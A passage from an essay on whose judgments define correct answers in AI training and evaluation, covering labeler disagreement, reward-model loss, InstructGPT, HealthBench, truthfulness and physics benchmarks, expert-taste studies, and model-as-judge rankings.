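where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each person is right 70% of the time, a panel of five is right 84% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. But voting works differently when labelers disagree about what a word covers. Suppose everyone knows all about tomatoes, but only 40% of labelers use "fruit" as the questioner does. A panel of five would give the questioner's answer 32% of the time, and a larger panel would give it even less often.

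The three roles correspond only roughly to the three main candidates for G, the group whose informed answers count as correct. The extension model is like deferring to the questioner, evidence about facts is like deferring to scientists, and the other two rows of the table are like deferring to ordinary users.

Designers are the questioners only while they test their own system. After they release it, customers ask most of the questions, and labelers who imitate the designers may misread what the customers want.

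The evidence model treats scientists as people who know more about a thing. This explains epistemic deference but not semantic deference, as when patients let doctors define "arthritis." Doctors who define a word have something like authority, but they don't get it by representing the public, which Coyne thinks is the only way labelers are likely to get it.

Ordinary users can have authority over what a system does without having authority over what a word covers. For example, Coyne would let representatives of the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, even though there is a fact about who won.

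Coyne recommends that developers use different methods for different questions. They could follow their own preferences about tone, consult knowledgeable people about medication doses, and survey the community about offensiveness. Like assigning authority by type of word, this approach is hard to apply when people disagree about the type, for instance about whether offensiveness depends on community opinion at all.

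### The team behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the clearest historical example of the extension model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They gave applicants a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. According to Coyne, they generally preferred applicants who agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time. Coyne also quotes their statement that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study."

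InstructGPT's labelers had to infer what each user wanted, and to skip requests that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who had only the text might misunderstand the user. The model therefore learned from contractors' guesses about users, made under the researchers' instructions. The researchers also changed what counted as a better response during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

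Pairs of screened labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whom the researchers hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made labelers agree more. The researchers may also have disagreed among themselves, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If labelers are to extend "the designers' judgment," someone has to decide whose judgment they should follow when the designers disagree.

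The training method hides the reasons for such disagreements. When a labeler prefers output A to output B as a response to request x, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an output, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If a share p of labelers prefer A, the average loss is lowest when

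r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 73% of labelers prefer A, the difference is about 1.0. It is the same whether every labeler found the choice difficult or 73% understood a word in the request one way and 27% understood it another way. In both cases, the next stage of training pushes the language model toward A.

Coyne also criticizes the instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless." A conscientious labeler couldn't tell from it whether to apply company policy, their own view or the standards of the community. If labelers choose differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions.

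In 2022, Anthropic took another approach to the concepts "helpful" and "harmless." Its researchers wrote, as Coyne reports, that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not reject people for disagreeing with the researchers. Coyne classifies this as the evidence model. But workers who decide for themselves what "harmless" covers are helping to define harmlessness as well as supplying evidence about it. They weren't a representative sample of the public, so it is hard to say why they should have that power.

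### Doctors who write the test

OpenAI sought experts for HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped to choose the criteria, write the scoring guides and compare the automatic grading with human judgment. According to TechRound, the test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending in a question from the user. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and a grader built on the language model GPT-4.1 applies it. OpenAI (2026) still used the test in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, and in September corrected the scores because it had set up the earlier run wrongly.

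Doctors are an obvious source of evidence about whether a symptom calls for an ambulance, but it is less clear that they should decide how many points an answer gets for urging the user to call one and how many for being easy to understand. Patients ask the questions, and they might weigh the two differently even if they knew as much medicine as the doctors.

OpenAI reports that seven of its older models scored between 32.0% and 67.2% on the whole test, but between 88.7% and 96.5% on a subset with criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Most of the difference between the models therefore comes from the other criteria. Those criteria may be harder to meet, but some may also reflect one doctor's idea of a good answer.

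Physicians who answered the test's questions without AI did worse than the most advanced models of the time, according to National Law Review. This doesn't discredit the physicians' checklists, since people can often recognize a good answer that they wouldn't have written. But it makes "what doctors would say" an ambiguous standard, and developers who adopt it must choose between the answer a doctor would write and the answer a doctor would approve.

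### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how models should behave. Anthropic did so by adapting Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does work that labelers would otherwise do by comparing outputs with written principles. The developer normally chooses these principles, but for Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them.

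Coyne thinks this method probably mixes the authority and evidence models. The public has authority over the principles, while the language model supplies evidence about what the words in them mean. This gives the public less control than it may seem to have. Suppose people vote for the principle "Do not give dangerous advice" but disagree about whether advice about fasting is dangerous. The vote settles the wording, but the language model's interpretation of "dangerous" then determines whether the principle covers that advice.

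In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the document, and OpenAI revised it in response to some disagreements it found persuasive. Because OpenAI could reject what people said, the survey provided evidence about public opinion but gave participants no authority in Coyne's sense. Coyne warns that a company that claims to follow the public while keeping control may seem to have passed responsibility for harm to the public when the company is still responsible.

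A research method called jury learning makes the choice of group explicit. It trains a model of each labeler in a data set, and whoever uses the resulting system can specify which people or groups should decide a case, and in what proportions. In effect, the user sets G and the weight of each member's vote by hand. Coyne counts jury learning as an example of the authority model, but the person who selects the jury also has a good deal of authority.

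### What truth tests count as true

Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they couldn't compare the model's statements with its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, which they defined as "whether the model's statements about the world are true." They checked how often the model made up information in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, and tested it on a set of questions called TruthfulQA. They conceded that these measures capture only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness.

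TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. This rule separates facts from popular misconceptions, but it doesn't help when a word has both a popular and a technical sense. "A tomato is a vegetable" is literally true as cooks use the word, but false in the sense the importers' lawyers argued for in *Nix v. Hedden*. Whoever writes the reference answers to such a question has to choose a sense or accept more than one answer.

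Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*, a physics test, and turned the answers into numbers or short sequences that a program could check. After the final runs, they discovered that two of the problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted answers based on any convention the AI systems had used. This is a sensible way to avoid marking a difference in wording as a mistake, but it works only if someone notices that a question has several readings.

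### When the experts' answer is wrong

In the same test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Other physics tests have had similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading tests and concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the best models were close to the maximum score.

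The specialists had made factual errors. One problem asks for the size of the disturbances that form in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate. A physicist who corrects a mistake in the calculation has a better answer to the same question, because they still mean the same thing by "size" and "disturbance." Any competent physicist who understood everything about the problem would give that answer, so it doesn't matter which physicist G contains.

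A mismatch with experts is harder to interpret when the experts are judging quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. They recruited 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each AI-written proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for "a considered opinion."

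Researchers who compared proposals written for the same prompt agreed only 53% of the time before discussing them, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore selected 92 pairs for the final test on which agreement was more likely. The reference label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy, the team drew scores at random from researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with that person. The proposal with the higher score matched the reference label 77% of the time.

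Baig and colleagues call this figure the accuracy of human experts, but it measures how often experts agree with one another. Nobody can redo a calculation to find out who was right in the other 23%. The table shows why researchers disagreed, according to a language model's classification of the transcripts of their discussions. The last column is an interpretation, not part of the study.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share | Would full information settle it? |
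|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Probably |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| They expected different results, for instance about how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Yes, but nobody has the information yet |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Perhaps |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Not necessarily |
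| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

On this reading, more than half of the disagreements were about facts, and an idealized judge could resolve them. But two researchers may understand every detail and still prefer different proposals if one cares most about importance and the other about feasibility. An AI that sides with one of them hasn't made the kind of mistake the physicists made.

Developers can also change what they score models against. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has two sets of labels for the same research proposals, one derived from conference reviews and the other from experts who read only the proposals. It scores the same model predictions against each set, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of experts. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses no expert labels. It gives AI agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025, has them write proposals, and compares these with the papers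 researchers in the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities' taste.

This use of later papers shares some drawbacks with letting future usage decide what a word means now. A brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts against the agent that suggested it, and an AI whose advice researchers follow will seem to have better taste.

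### Models as labelers

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human labelers because models are cheaper and faster. How well a model reproduces expert labels depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models, all since superseded, the guidelines that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had used. When prompted directly for an answer, the best model matched the experts' labels 69% of the time on average, ranging from 47% on one legal task to 87% on another. When three models discussed their answers, accuracy improved and they ended up agreeing almost perfectly, but many of their shared answers still differed from the experts' labels.

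Newer models also struggle with difficult categories. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used six models to identify teaching strategies in transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months labeling transcripts and improving a codebook, a document that defines each label. Models that followed the finished codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 57.8% of the time. The researchers then returned to the earliest version and had experts label some cases on which the models disagreed and explain their reasons. A language model used these explanations to revise the codebook, and accuracy rose to 64.9%.

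Models reproduced the experts' labels less reliably when given the experts' own definitions than when given definitions that a model had drawn from a few of the experts' decisions. People who can apply a category consistently may be unable to define it well, as with Wittgenstein's example of "game." A developer who wants a model to use a word as scientists do may therefore learn more from difficult examples that the scientists have labeled, with their reasons, than from their official definition.

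To find the difficult cases, He and colleagues calculated how widely the models' answers were spread:

D = −Σ p_c · log₂(p_c) / log₂(n)

Here p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If six models split evenly between two labels, D is about 0.39. He and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the definition may be unclear, which could help an AI recognize when to answer "unclear." A low value is less informative, because the models may have learned the same sense of a word from similar text, and the questioner may mean a different one.

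### Whose usage a model judge reproduces

Many developers have a model judge which of two systems gives better answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether the choice of judge matters. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the response they prefer. Each human vote therefore came from the questioner. Five judge models evaluated the same pairs of responses in both orders, and Han and Kim ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

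They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the judges. The table converts these values into numbers of pairs, out of the 36 that nine systems form, and gives kappa (agreement beyond chance) for individual comparisons.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Pairs of systems ranked opposite to voters |
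|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Two small, inexpensive models matched the voters more closely than any other judge, including the larger Claude models. Han and Kim point out that matching the voters more closely doesn't make a judge's verdicts more correct. A voter may prefer a confident answer that contains an error, and a more capable judge may notice the error. Each comparison also has only one vote, which may have been careless. Three of the judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of the three declared a tie. If they had disagreed independently, one would expect 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may often have chosen the worse response.

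Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for asking people. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the Arena's team in which 12 models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all 12 chose the same response, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

None of this shows whose sense of "better" a model judge reproduces. Coyne suggests that a model draws on the text from which it first learned language, and that its judgments may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture. But that text alone would not easily explain why the company that trained a judge should matter. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own companies' systems more than the voters did, while Haiku favored its company's systems less. Later training, with labels and principles the developer chose, probably accounts for some of these differences.

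For the safety proposals, Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models did so anyway, and when Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs they tested. Companies train chatbots to follow instructions, so chatbots may count a proposal as good if it does what the prompt asked.

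A developer may not be able to choose G just by telling the judge to answer as a botanist or as a cook. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues found that agreement between labels depended more on which model produced them than on which expert the model was told to imitate. A developer who wants a botanist's answers would need to compare the model's labels with those of real botanists.
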